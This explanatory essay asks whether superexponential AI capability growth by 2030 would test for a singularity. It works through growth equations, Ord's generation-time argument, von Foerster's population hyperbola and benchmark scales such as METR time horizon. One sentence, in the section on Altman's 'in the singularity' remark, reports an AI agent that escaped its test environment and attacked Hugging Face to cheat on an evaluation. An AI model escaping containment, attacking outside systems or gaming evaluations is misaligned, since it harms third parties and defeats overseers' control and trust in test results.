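# Superexponential AI progress as a test for a singularity: what to look for by 2030 and what its absence would mean

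## The claim and what it depends on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves so quickly that people can no longer follow or predict it. Mathematicians were discussing a similar idea in the 1950s. Today researchers measure AI progress by scoring each new system on standard tests. According to some forecasts, a singularity will come only if progress measured this way becomes superexponential.

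A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, such as 10% a month. It grows superexponentially when that percentage keeps rising without limit, such as 10% one month, 20% the next, then 30%, and so on. This distinction lets us state the forecast as an argument with three premises.

1. There is no singularity without superexponential growth in AI capability.
2. If such growth is coming on the path that current forecasts describe, it will be visible by 2030.
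3. If it is not visible by then, a near singularity becomes much less likely, and people should change their plans.

Different writers have defended different parts of this, usually in slightly different words, and the parts are not equally strong.

### What people mean by "singularity"

The claim depends heavily on what "singularity" means. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam reported that John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of technology approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, without superhuman intelligence.

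In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats this paper as the origin of the idea. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so Good's machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could presumably do the same, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good doesn't say in this passage how fast that would happen. He also doesn't rule out that each machine improves on the last by a smaller margin than before, in which case the explosion would fizzle out.

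Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on how far ahead we can predict. It is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", because minds greater than ours would be driving events. He expected it between 2005 and 2030 and said he would be surprised if it came earlier or later.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes the singularity as technological change so fast that it ruptures human history. He says the rupture exists only from the point of view of people with present-day brains, and that growth rates stay finite, though extraordinarily large.

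In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity goes to infinity, and some growth curves reach one at a finite date. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion, as Thorstad (2024) describes it in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality at some earlier date, and expresses doubt that anyone in the field believes otherwise. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), notes that people now use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, whether or not the underlying curve has a mathematical singularity.

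Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the term in this loose sense on a podcast on 25 July 2026, when he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) quotes the remark and disputes it. Elon Musk wrote much the same on X. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

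When Elon Musk and Sam Altman claimed that we had reached the singularity, nothing had become infinite, and neither man claimed that people could no longer follow what was happening. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman described a gradual transformation in a 2025 essay, with each new capability soon becoming routine. On that view, "in the singularity" means something like "in the early part of a very large change", which may well be true but is very hard to check. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed for the article, pointed out that the escaped models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, went further in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Seth thinks people could identify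 a singularity only in hindsight, because an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from any point on it. The feeling of having reached a turning point is therefore not evidence of one.

Seth's point is a good reason to want a test based on growth rates. Steady exponential growth feels dramatic at every moment, even though its doubling time is constant. Under superexponential growth the doubling time keeps shrinking, and we can measure that.

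### What there is to measure

A capability measure is a number based on what an AI system can do. The simplest kind is a score on a fixed test, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and others mostly cannot, even with access to Google. OpenAI's GPT-4 did little better than guessing on it in 2023, and its o1 scored 70% in October 2024. Forecasters prefer measures with no upper limit, because a score that cannot go above 100% is useless for telling one kind of long-run growth from another.

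They usually plot these on a logarithmic chart, where each equal step up the vertical axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, as in 1, 10, 100, 1,000. Something that doubles every year climbs the same distance every year on such a chart, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. Superexponential growth bends the line upwards, and a slowing growth rate bends it downwards. Kurzweil plotted the speed per dollar of 49 computers and calculators from across the twentieth century this way and found that the line bent upwards. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time of the essay.

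The best-known measure of this kind for AI is the time horizon, introduced by the evaluation group METR. METR takes a set of tasks in software, cybersecurity and AI research, and estimates how long human experts need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, gives horizons of a few seconds for GPT-2, a few minutes for GPT-4, and more than 16 hours for the leading models of September 2026, which exceeded METR's original scale. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for those leading models is about three hours. The 50% horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. A single change like that is a shift to faster exponential growth, whereas superexponential growth would require the doubling time to keep falling.

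The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many tests into a single scale, because each test can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Suppose a 2023 model scores 60% on an easy test and zero on a hard one, while a 2026 model scores 100% on the easy test and 60% on the hard one. Neither test alone can measure the gap between them. But if models from the years between have taken both tests, a statistician can use their scores to estimate how much harder the second test is and place every model on the same scale.

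Effective compute measures the inputs to AI systems rather than their outputs. It is the computing power in use multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If researchers find a way to train the same model with a third of the chips, a company's effective compute triples even if it buys nothing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows roughly tenfold a year. They multiply the yearly increases in computation per dollar (1.5 times), spending (2.5 times) and algorithmic efficiency (about 3 times), then round the result down from 11.25. Growth has compounded so much that, according to 80,000 Hours, the chips that trained GPT-4 in three months could have trained a model as good as GPT-2 about 300,000 times over.

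Recursive self-improvement is the process that might make any of these curves bend upwards. The term covers any contribution by AI systems to the research that produces better AI systems, from a little help for human researchers to full automation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the small example of an AI system that found a faster way to multiply matrices. Neural networks perform this calculation constantly, so the speed-up makes the next system slightly cheaper to build.

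As of December 2026, AI has solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, including some that people had tried to solve for decades, and it often completes software tasks that would take an expert a day or more. It remains unreliable at long, ill-defined work that depends on a lot of context, so it still cannot do most office jobs.

### How well the premises hold up

Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the singularity, comes close to saying that it requires superexponential growth. Advocates of an intelligence explosion typically imagine machines several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and exponential growth is often too slow to produce them explosively. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. Most authors have therefore assumed faster growth, although the philosopher David Chalmers modelled the explosion as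 exponential. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, makes the same point with the example of a savings account, which grows exponentially at 1% interest but never gives its owner a wealth explosion.

These examples show that slow exponential growth is not enough, but they don't rule out faster exponential growth. Thorstad's twenty years come from a doubling time of two years. A quantity that doubles every four months grows a thousandfold in a little over three years, and effective compute, growing tenfold a year, does so in three. Capability may lag well behind effective compute. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential growth in capability, linear growth, or something in between. Still, the objection depends on the speed of growth as much as on the shape of the curve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence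 Explosions* gives the clearest counterexample to the idea that growth must be superexponential. If AI made research ten times faster and the speedup then stayed at ten, the curve would keep its old shape, with no superexponential growth once the faster pace had set in, but the world would get a decade of progress every year.

The premise that a singularity requires superexponential progress is true by definition if "singularity" has its mathematical meaning. It is plausible if the word means a sudden break, and doubtful if it means what Vinge meant, a point beyond which people can't predict events, because a steep enough exponential could also make events unpredictable.

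The idea that the matter will be settled by about 2030 comes mostly from an 80,000 Hours article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. The article was first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Companies have driven progress by adding computing power and researchers at rates they cannot keep up much beyond 2030. By then, either AI systems will be earning enough money and doing enough of the research to keep progress going, or progress will slow. The article puts the "moment of truth" at 2028–2032.

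This is close to the second premise but not the same, because progress can continue without becoming superexponential. If the supply of chips slowed just as AI systems took over more of the research, the two effects might roughly cancel. The line on the chart would then stay straight even though the feedback loop was strong.

Not all the forecasts place the upward bend before 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose work 80,000 Hours cites, expects an automated coder around 2027–2030, and AI that beats human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks one to three years after that. The 80,000 Hours article gives rough odds of 40% for transformative AI within a few years, 30% for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% for everything else, but cautions that each number can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Someone who holds those odds should not be very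 surprised if the trend is still a straight line in 2030. Kurzweil expected human-level AI around 2029, but did not expect people and machines to merge until around 2045.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises a more basic objection. Whether growth ends in a mathematical singularity depends on the whole curve, but any measurement covers only part of it. Growth could look modest for ten years and then take off, or look explosive and then level out. Without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, finite data can provide some evidence for or against an explosion but can neither confirm it nor rule it out. This objection applies only partly to the second premise, which concerns only the path that current forecasts describe. A forecast supplies the missing assumptions, so observations can show that particular forecast to be wrong, although they can't rule out every possible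 singularity in the same way.

An 80,000 Hours article again comes closest to addressing what the absence of superexponential progress would mean. It argues that if AI that can contribute to AI research has not arrived before 2028–2032, the chance of its arriving in any given year falls substantially, because computing power and the research workforce will be growing more slowly. This argument, too, is about a capability rather than a growth rate, so it applies here only to the extent that the capability would have produced visible superexponential growth. Not seeing such growth is weak evidence against a singularity if there was a fair chance of not seeing it anyway.

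Vinge set an early precedent for reasoning from absence in 1993. He suggested that if no singularity were on its way, computer hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design of such complex machines. The result would look like a golden age but would also be the end of progress. Hardware did not level off then, and computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues. This is some support for Vinge's forecast of a singularity, though many people who expected no singularity also expected computers to keep improving.

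Donations and career choices already depend partly on whether people expect a singularity. According to Thorstad, the singularity hypothesis has helped shift philanthropic giving from global health and development to preventing catastrophe from self-improving AI, and 80,000 Hours urges its readers to change careers for related reasons. Donors who gave because they expected a runaway intelligence explosion would have cause to reconsider if there were no sign of one by 2030. They would have less reason to if their worry was that AI will advance too fast for safety research and governments to keep up, since a constant tenfold speed-up would cause that without a singularity.

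## Exponential, superexponential and singular growth

The first premise, that a singularity requires superexponential growth, is partly a mathematical claim, and that part can be settled. Whether it holds depends on how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next one and, less obviously, on how long each round of improvement takes.

### The growth equation

Let A be a measure of AI capability, and suppose that the speed at which A rises depends only on A itself. Economists usually write this as

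dA/dt = kA^p

where dA/dt is the amount A rises per unit of time, k is a constant that sets the pace, and p is the strength of the feedback. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it rises. When p is 2, doubling A quadruples that speed. The right value of p for AI research is an economic question, which turns largely on how fast good ideas run out.

If A grows at speed kA^p, its proportional growth rate is kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as A rises. If p is 1, the rate stays at k and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the rate rises without limit as A grows, and growth is superexponential.

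At p = 1 the solution is A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting value. For any other p it is

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) − (p−1)kt]^(−1/(p−1))

For p below 1, the bracket gets steadily larger and A follows a power of time. It rises in a straight line at p = 0 and as a quadratic at p = 1/2. For p above 1, the bracket shrinks at a constant speed, and A equals one divided by a power of the bracket. A number that shrinks at a constant speed reaches zero on a definite date, and on that date A becomes infinite. If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the date is

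t* = 1 / ((p−1) × g₀)

Suppose A starts at 1 and is growing at 10% a year. With p = 1/2, it reaches 4 after twenty years, and its growth slows to 5% a year. With p = 1, it reaches 7.4 in the same time. With p = 1.5, it reaches infinity in year 20, and with p = 2, in year 10. With p = 1.01, it takes a thousand years to reach infinity, and after the first century A is still less than twice what exponential growth would have produced. Any p above 1 therefore produces a singularity in the model, but it may be too far away to matter to anyone now alive.

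### Doublings that keep getting shorter

There is a way to see the same result without calculus. When p is 2, each doubling of A also doubles the growth rate, so the next doubling takes half as long. For other values above 1, each doubling takes a fraction s less time than the one before, where s = 1 − 2^(1−p). If the first doubling takes a time D, all the doublings together take

D + D(1−s) + D(1−s)² + … = D/s

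which is finite even though the number of doublings is not. If the first takes a year and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many fit into ten years. The first thousandfold rise takes six and a half years, the second a little over two years, and the third less than ten months.

Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, who had worked on machine reasoning since the 1950s, with first discussing this kind of growth in self-improving AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord of Oxford University, gives a simplified version. Human engineers have doubled computing speeds roughly every two years. Suppose AI systems take over this work and run on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes two years, but the AI engineers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. In this example, D is two years, s is one half,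 and the whole series takes four years.

The original model is less tidy. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that it would halve every two once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. His two equations are

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733c

The size of the whole research community is c, with the human part set at 1, x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the yearly spending on AI researchers. The constant 0.1733 makes x double every four years when c is 1. When the equations are combined, the growth of c depends on c², so the model behaves like the case p = 2 once the community is large. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff puts the infinity about 4.6 years away. With a tenth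 of the money it comes after about 11 years, and with a hundredth after about 21.5, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

The result is far more sensitive to the second equation's assumption that a given amount of research always produces the same percentage improvement in computing. Solomonoff admitted that costs had kept falling only because of radically new technologies, and that expecting more of them was a matter of faith based on past performance. He also took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

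### Five kinds of growth compared

Successive doubling times are a convenient way to tell different kinds of growth apart. The quantities in this table are invented.

| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times (months) | Months to a thousandfold rise | Reaches infinity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 … | 120 | No |
| Faster exponential | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 … | 40 | No |
| Step up in growth | 12, 12, 4, 4, 4 … | 56 | No |
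| Superexponential, not singular | 12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 … | 35 | No |
| Singular | 12, 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75 … | 24 | Yes, after 24 months |

A step up is easy to mistake for superexponential growth while it is happening, because the doubling time falls in both cases. In a step up it falls only once and then stays constant, as it has so far for METR's time horizon. The last two rows are even harder to tell apart, because their first two doublings are the same and the third differs by one month.

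In the superexponential row, the nth doubling takes 12/n months. These times shrink towards zero, but 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number you care to name, so the doublings never run out of time and the quantity is finite on every date. This pattern comes from a growth equation that Ord uses as his main example:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is log A, which rises by the same amount each time A doubles. The solution is A₀^(e^t), an exponential of an exponential. With time in years and A starting at 2, A is about 7 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. A curve with p = 2 and the same initial growth rate would reach infinity in under a year and a half.

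A log A lies between p = 1 and any higher p, and an economist might object that it is a contrived choice. Ord concedes that the zone is narrow but suggests how AI research might land in it. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each is slightly more productive when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log A, then their total productivity is proportional to A log A. Ord notes that Kurzweil also preferred this form because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

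Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and so on are a second example. A quantity growing this way would rise about 310-fold in a year, compared with threefold at a steady 10%. If the rates compound continuously, the curve is e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is also finite on every date. Someone who assumed the equation dA/dt = kA^p would conclude from the three rising rates that p was above 1 and that the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. Ord points out that rising growth rates do not prove that growth is singular.

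### The blow-up condition

There is a general test for whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time. Write the growth equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any rule that keeps A rising. The time A needs to climb a small step is the height of the step divided by the speed at that point. Adding up all the steps from A₀ to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

There is a singularity at t* if and only if the total time for A to grow without limit is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. The condition holds when dA/dt is proportional to any power of A above 1. It narrowly fails for A log A but holds for A(log A)².

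Whether growth is singular or only superexponential matters for judging the mathematical form of the premise, but very little for judging how dangerous the next few years might be. With f(A) = A log A, which gives superexponential growth without a singularity, A grows from 2 to 10^100 in less than six years. Nothing measurable in the real world has that much room to grow, so the process would hit some physical limit long before anybody could tell whether the underlying curve was singular.

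### How long the feedback loop takes

All the differential equations so far assume that an improvement feeds back instantly. Real AI development is slower, because a company spends months training a model before the model can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and his most important result concerns it.

Suppose each system in a loop of fixed length has capability A and builds a successor that is better by A². In continuous time this is the case p = 2, which reaches infinity in finite time. In separate steps, starting from 1, the sequence runs 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. Only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite. The same is true of any other rule for the size of the steps.

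To reach infinity on a finite date, then, AI systems would have to go through infinitely many generations before that date. Generation times must shrink towards zero, and quickly enough for their sum to be finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2, which is quick enough. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are too slow. Writing T_n for the length of the nth generation and ΔA_n for the improvement it brings, Ord proves that A reaches infinity on a finite date if and only if

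- the sum of all the T_n is finite, and
- the sum of all the ΔA_n is infinite.

Exceeding one requirement doesn't make up for missing the other. If generation times shrink as 1/n, there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A, which is extremely fast improvement. But if generation times shrink as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A, so that each step is smaller than the last.

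The D/s formula also assumes that each doubling speeds up the next. In the sequence above, the jump from 1,806 to 3,263,442 contains almost eleven doublings, but they arrive together in one new system, so they cannot speed each other up. If the generation time stays the same, the average doubling time can therefore fall towards zero without producing a singularity.

The result also holds if AI improves continuously rather than in separate generations, as when engineers adopt a faster piece of code as soon as it works. Ord considers a smooth version in which today's speed of progress depends on how capable AI was a fixed time T ago. Over the next period of length T, the speed depends only on levels that AI has already reached. Those levels are all finite, so A is still finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to every later period, so any fixed delay, even one second, prevents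 A from becoming infinite in finite time.

Ord thinks the delay is very unlikely to shrink to nothing. Developing a new generation of chip-making machines takes decades and improving the main training of a model takes months, while rewriting the software that surrounds a model can take seconds. The fast loops account for only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and would probably stop yielding much if the slow ones stopped improving. This engineering judgement seems safe, since it only has to establish that some delay remains. But the theorem offers very little reassurance, because even the fixed-length loop above multiplied A by three million in five generations.

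### Four phases of an explosion

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases, which he numbers from zero, if generation time has a floor and each generation multiplies A by about the same factor. In an invented example, each generation doubles A and at first takes six months.

In phase 0 people do all the research, and A grows exponentially, doubling every six months. In phase 1 AI does more and more of the work and the generation time falls, say by 10% each time. If that continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into five years. But if no generation can take less than a month, the process reaches that floor after 17 generations, a little over four years in. In phase 2 growth is exponential again, but A now doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold each year. In phase 3 A approaches some upper limit and the curve flattens into an S shape. Ord lists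 several possible limits, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and warns that growth could stall well short of any theoretical maximum.

Only phase 1, which Ord describes as super-exponential in shape, has a rising growth rate. No part of this path meets the strict definition, which requires the growth rate to rise without limit. Growth instead shifts gradually from one exponential to a much faster one. An observer in the middle of phase 1 would see doubling times shrinking and could easily fit a curve to them that reaches infinity at a finite date.

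### A curve that pointed to November 2026

World population gave researchers exactly that experience. As IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) recounts, Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of the number of people alive at various times over two thousand years, and published an equation for them in *Science* in 1960. They reasoned that people, unlike most animals, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running short of food. Their best fit was

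N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This is the growth equation with p very close to 2, a curve known as a hyperbola. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero in mid-November 2026, give or take five and a half years on the authors' own estimate. They chose Friday the 13th as a joke, according to Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, because it was von Foerster's birthday.

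UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) describes the model as exponential, which is a common mistake. The model is hyperbolic and gives an infinite population in November 2026, whereas exponential growth at the 2% a year of the 1960s would have produced between 11 and 12 billion people by then. The actual population was 8.06 billion in 2023, when the formula gives roughly 50 billion.

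The forecast did well for a long time. Umpleby's 1987 letter in *Science* was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK says it began to fall behind around 1993. The growth rate had stopped rising much earlier. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) tabulates the rate by decade, and the formula's growth rates are easy to calculate for comparison.

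| Decade | Yearly growth on von Foerster's curve | Actual yearly growth, from Kremer |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

Population growth had stopped accelerating by the 1970s, but the baby boom had pushed the total so far above the hyperbola that it took another two decades to fall below it. Anyone who checked only the total in 1990 would have concluded that the hyperbola had predicted population well. A test for superexponential growth therefore needs to track the growth rate.

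The immediate cause of the slowdown in population growth was fewer births. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Kremer, an economist, offers an explanation for both the slowdown and the acceleration before it. In his model, more people means more potential inventors, and their inventions let the world support more people, so the growth rate is proportional to the population. This fits most of the record, in which growth rises from about 0.0003% a year in the distant past to 2% in the 1960s. He also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that began with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. But a population can't adjust instantly to better technology, so incomes gradually rise, and at high incomes people have fewer children, which weakens the feedback that drove the acceleration.

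Yakovenko, a physicist, suggests that hyperbolic growth had to end once the time the population took to grow substantially became comparable to a human lifespan. This resembles the argument from generation time, since people can't reproduce arbitrarily fast. Biology would certainly have ended hyperbolic growth before 2026, but it probably didn't end it in the 1970s, because families were then choosing to have fewer children than they could have had. So a feedback loop can weaken well before it reaches its minimum generation time.

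The date at which the curve would reach infinity was also less certain than it looked. Yakovenko refitted the curve to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a true hyperbola only between about 1700 and 2000, which would reach infinity in 2030. Growth in the preceding millennia was also faster than exponential, but its extrapolation would reach infinity in 3130. Industry and fossil fuels brought the extrapolated date forward by eleven centuries, and a more careful fit to the earlier data could not have revealed that change.

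### The same curve in world output

Economic output has a similar history. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) going back to 10,000 BCE. The model adds random shocks to the growth equation, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the whole path. The best estimate of p is 1.55, with a standard error of 0.05. In the model, an explosion is practically certain, with a median date of 2047.

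Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He suggests the result could mean that output is about to grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that it could collapse if growth destroys something it depends on, such as natural resources. Either way, he concludes that the world economy is less stable than one would think from two centuries of steady growth. He also argues for acceleration on theoretical grounds, because once a standard growth model lets technology, population and capital all respond to output, steady growth almost never emerges unless the modeller assumes it.

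The economy may have stopped growing hyperbolically some time ago, as population did. On a smooth curve with p = 1.55 that reaches its singularity in 2047, output would have grown about 2.6-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled. Income per person in the United States has grown at around 1.7% a year since 1820 with no lasting acceleration. Roodman thinks it hard to rule out that this steady growth is a temporary pause in a longer acceleration, and the historical series is not enough to tell whether it is a pause or a lasting change.

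Other kinds of curve besides a hyperbola can also model the long acceleration. Roodman describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson that treats two million years of output as a sum of exponentials, with faster ones overtaking slower ones at the agricultural and industrial revolutions. In this model growth speeds up in steps, and Hanson suggested that the next step would bring a doubling time measured in days. An earlier model by Ronald Lee, in which population and technology drive each other, can produce double exponentials, which are superexponential but stay finite at every date. All three kinds of growth can therefore account for a long history of acceleration, but only hyperbolic growth implies a singularity.

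### Whether a singularity needs superexponential growth

The first premise is correct in its mathematical sense. If the growth rate never exceeds some ceiling g, then A never exceeds A₀e^(gt), which is finite on every date, so A can reach infinity in finite time only if its growth rate rises without limit. But a growth rate that rises without limit doesn't guarantee a singularity. Growth is superexponential without a singularity if dA/dt = A log A, or if each cycle of a feedback loop takes a fixed time and produces improvements that grow faster than in proportion to A.

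The premise is much weaker if "singularity" has its informal meaning. Superexponential growth isn't enough, since a curve with p = 1.01 can stay close to an ordinary exponential for a century. It also doesn't seem necessary. In the table of invented quantities, the faster exponential took only five months longer than the superexponential curve to rise a thousandfold. In phase 2 of the worked example, the growth rate stops rising, so a test for superexponential growth would be negative even though AI was improving about 4,000-fold a year.

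## How the choice of measure changes the answer

The growth equation does not define A, so somebody has to choose how to measure it. Two people can plot the same AI systems' improvement on different scales and disagree about whether progress is exponential, without either making a mistake.

### One improvement, three curves

Chess is the simplest example. In Elo ratings, the usual measure of a player's strength, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a program gains 100 points a year, its rating rises linearly. But its odds of beating an opponent that started level with it and never improves grow exponentially, reaching ten to one after four years, a hundred to one after eight and a thousand to one after twelve. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so anyone who reports that chess programs have improved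 linearly could equally well report that they have improved exponentially.

The same progress can also be superexponential on a third scale. Lewis (2026) found in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that each additional six percentage points in the share of METR's tasks a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its time horizon. This table shows an invented model whose score rises by six points in each period.

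| Period | Tasks completed | Time horizon | Tasks attempted per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 1 hour | 2.8 |
| 2 | 70% | 2 hours | 3.3 |
| 3 | 76% | 4 hours | 4.2 |
| 4 | 82% | 8 hours | 5.6 |
| 5 | 88% | 16 hours | 8.3 |
| 6 | 94% | 32 hours | 16.7 |

The score rises linearly, while the time horizon rises exponentially. The last column grows by 20%, then 25%, 33%, 50% and 100%, and would become infinite if the score rose another six points.

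ECI and time horizon differ in much the same way. To calculate ECI, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the test's difficulty D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C−D)))

where α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, found that C rises linearly over time, even though the calculation uses no dates. Time horizon has risen roughly exponentially over the same years. To compare the two, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon, which makes it roughly linear too. The fit to a straight line is only rough, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that ECI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024.

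ECI also has no true zero. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and scores 150 on the current one, only because Epoch AI changed the units. Percentage growth in ECI is therefore meaningless, just as it is meaningless to call 2°C twice as hot as 1°C. Exponential and superexponential growth are both defined by percentage growth, so strictly speaking ECI can't show either, only whether the number of points gained per year is constant or changing.

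Lewis doubts that any of these scales is the right one. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, this update would have added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from people, because the time a person needs grows explosively as a task gets harder for them. Steady gains in an AI system's ability would then multiply the length of the tasks it can do. But employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long might be twice as useful.

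The time-horizon scale is also unevenly spaced. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. They found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason why longer tasks should follow the pattern of the existing ones. If week-long and month-long tasks turned out to be about equally hard, the time horizon would jump from a week to a month, which would look superexponential even if AI were improving no faster than before.

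### What taking logarithms cannot remove

Taking logarithms can turn superexponential growth into exponential or linear growth. The curve A₀^(e^t) is superexponential, but its logarithm, e^t × log A₀, is an ordinary exponential, and taking the logarithm again gives a straight line.

Singular growth survives the same treatment. If A = 1/(10 − t), then A reaches 100 shortly before year 10 and a million slightly later. Its logarithm (to base 10) is only 2 and then 6 at those moments, but it also passes every finite number before year 10. In terms of the growth equation, if dA/dt = kA^p and B is the natural logarithm of A, then

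dB/dt = ke^((p−1)B)

which reaches infinity on the same date as A whenever p is above 1.

Ord generalises this to any two measures he calls similar, meaning that if either grows without bound, so does the other. Similar measures always give the same answer about whether and when there is a singularity, but they can differ on whether growth is superexponential.

Two measures are not similar if one has a ceiling and the other doesn't. In the table above, tasks per failure would become infinite when the score reached 100%, even though a perfect test score is nothing extraordinary. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics, an infinity that comes from how something is measured. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact.

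A test by 2030 is difficult because data can show whether growth rates are rising, but the answer may change with the scale used to measure progress. No finite run of data can settle whether growth is singular, even though that depends little on the scale.

### How a time horizon becomes infinite

Time horizon could go to infinity without anything else doing so. Ord likens it to the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. Suppose an AI agent has a 5% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. Its time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of finishing, is then about 13.5 hours. At 1% an hour, the horizon rises to 69 hours, and at zero it is infinite.

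METR doesn't assume a constant rate of mistakes. It fits a curve for each model in which

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(task length in minutes)

The 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes, where a measures the model's reliability on one-minute tasks and b measures how quickly its reliability falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, a is about 4.1 and b about 0.58, which gives a little over two hours. If a stayed the same and b fell to 0.41, the horizon would be 17 hours. At 0.205 it would be two years, and at 0.1 about four million years. At b = 0 it would be infinite, but the model would still fail about one task in sixty, whatever the task's length.

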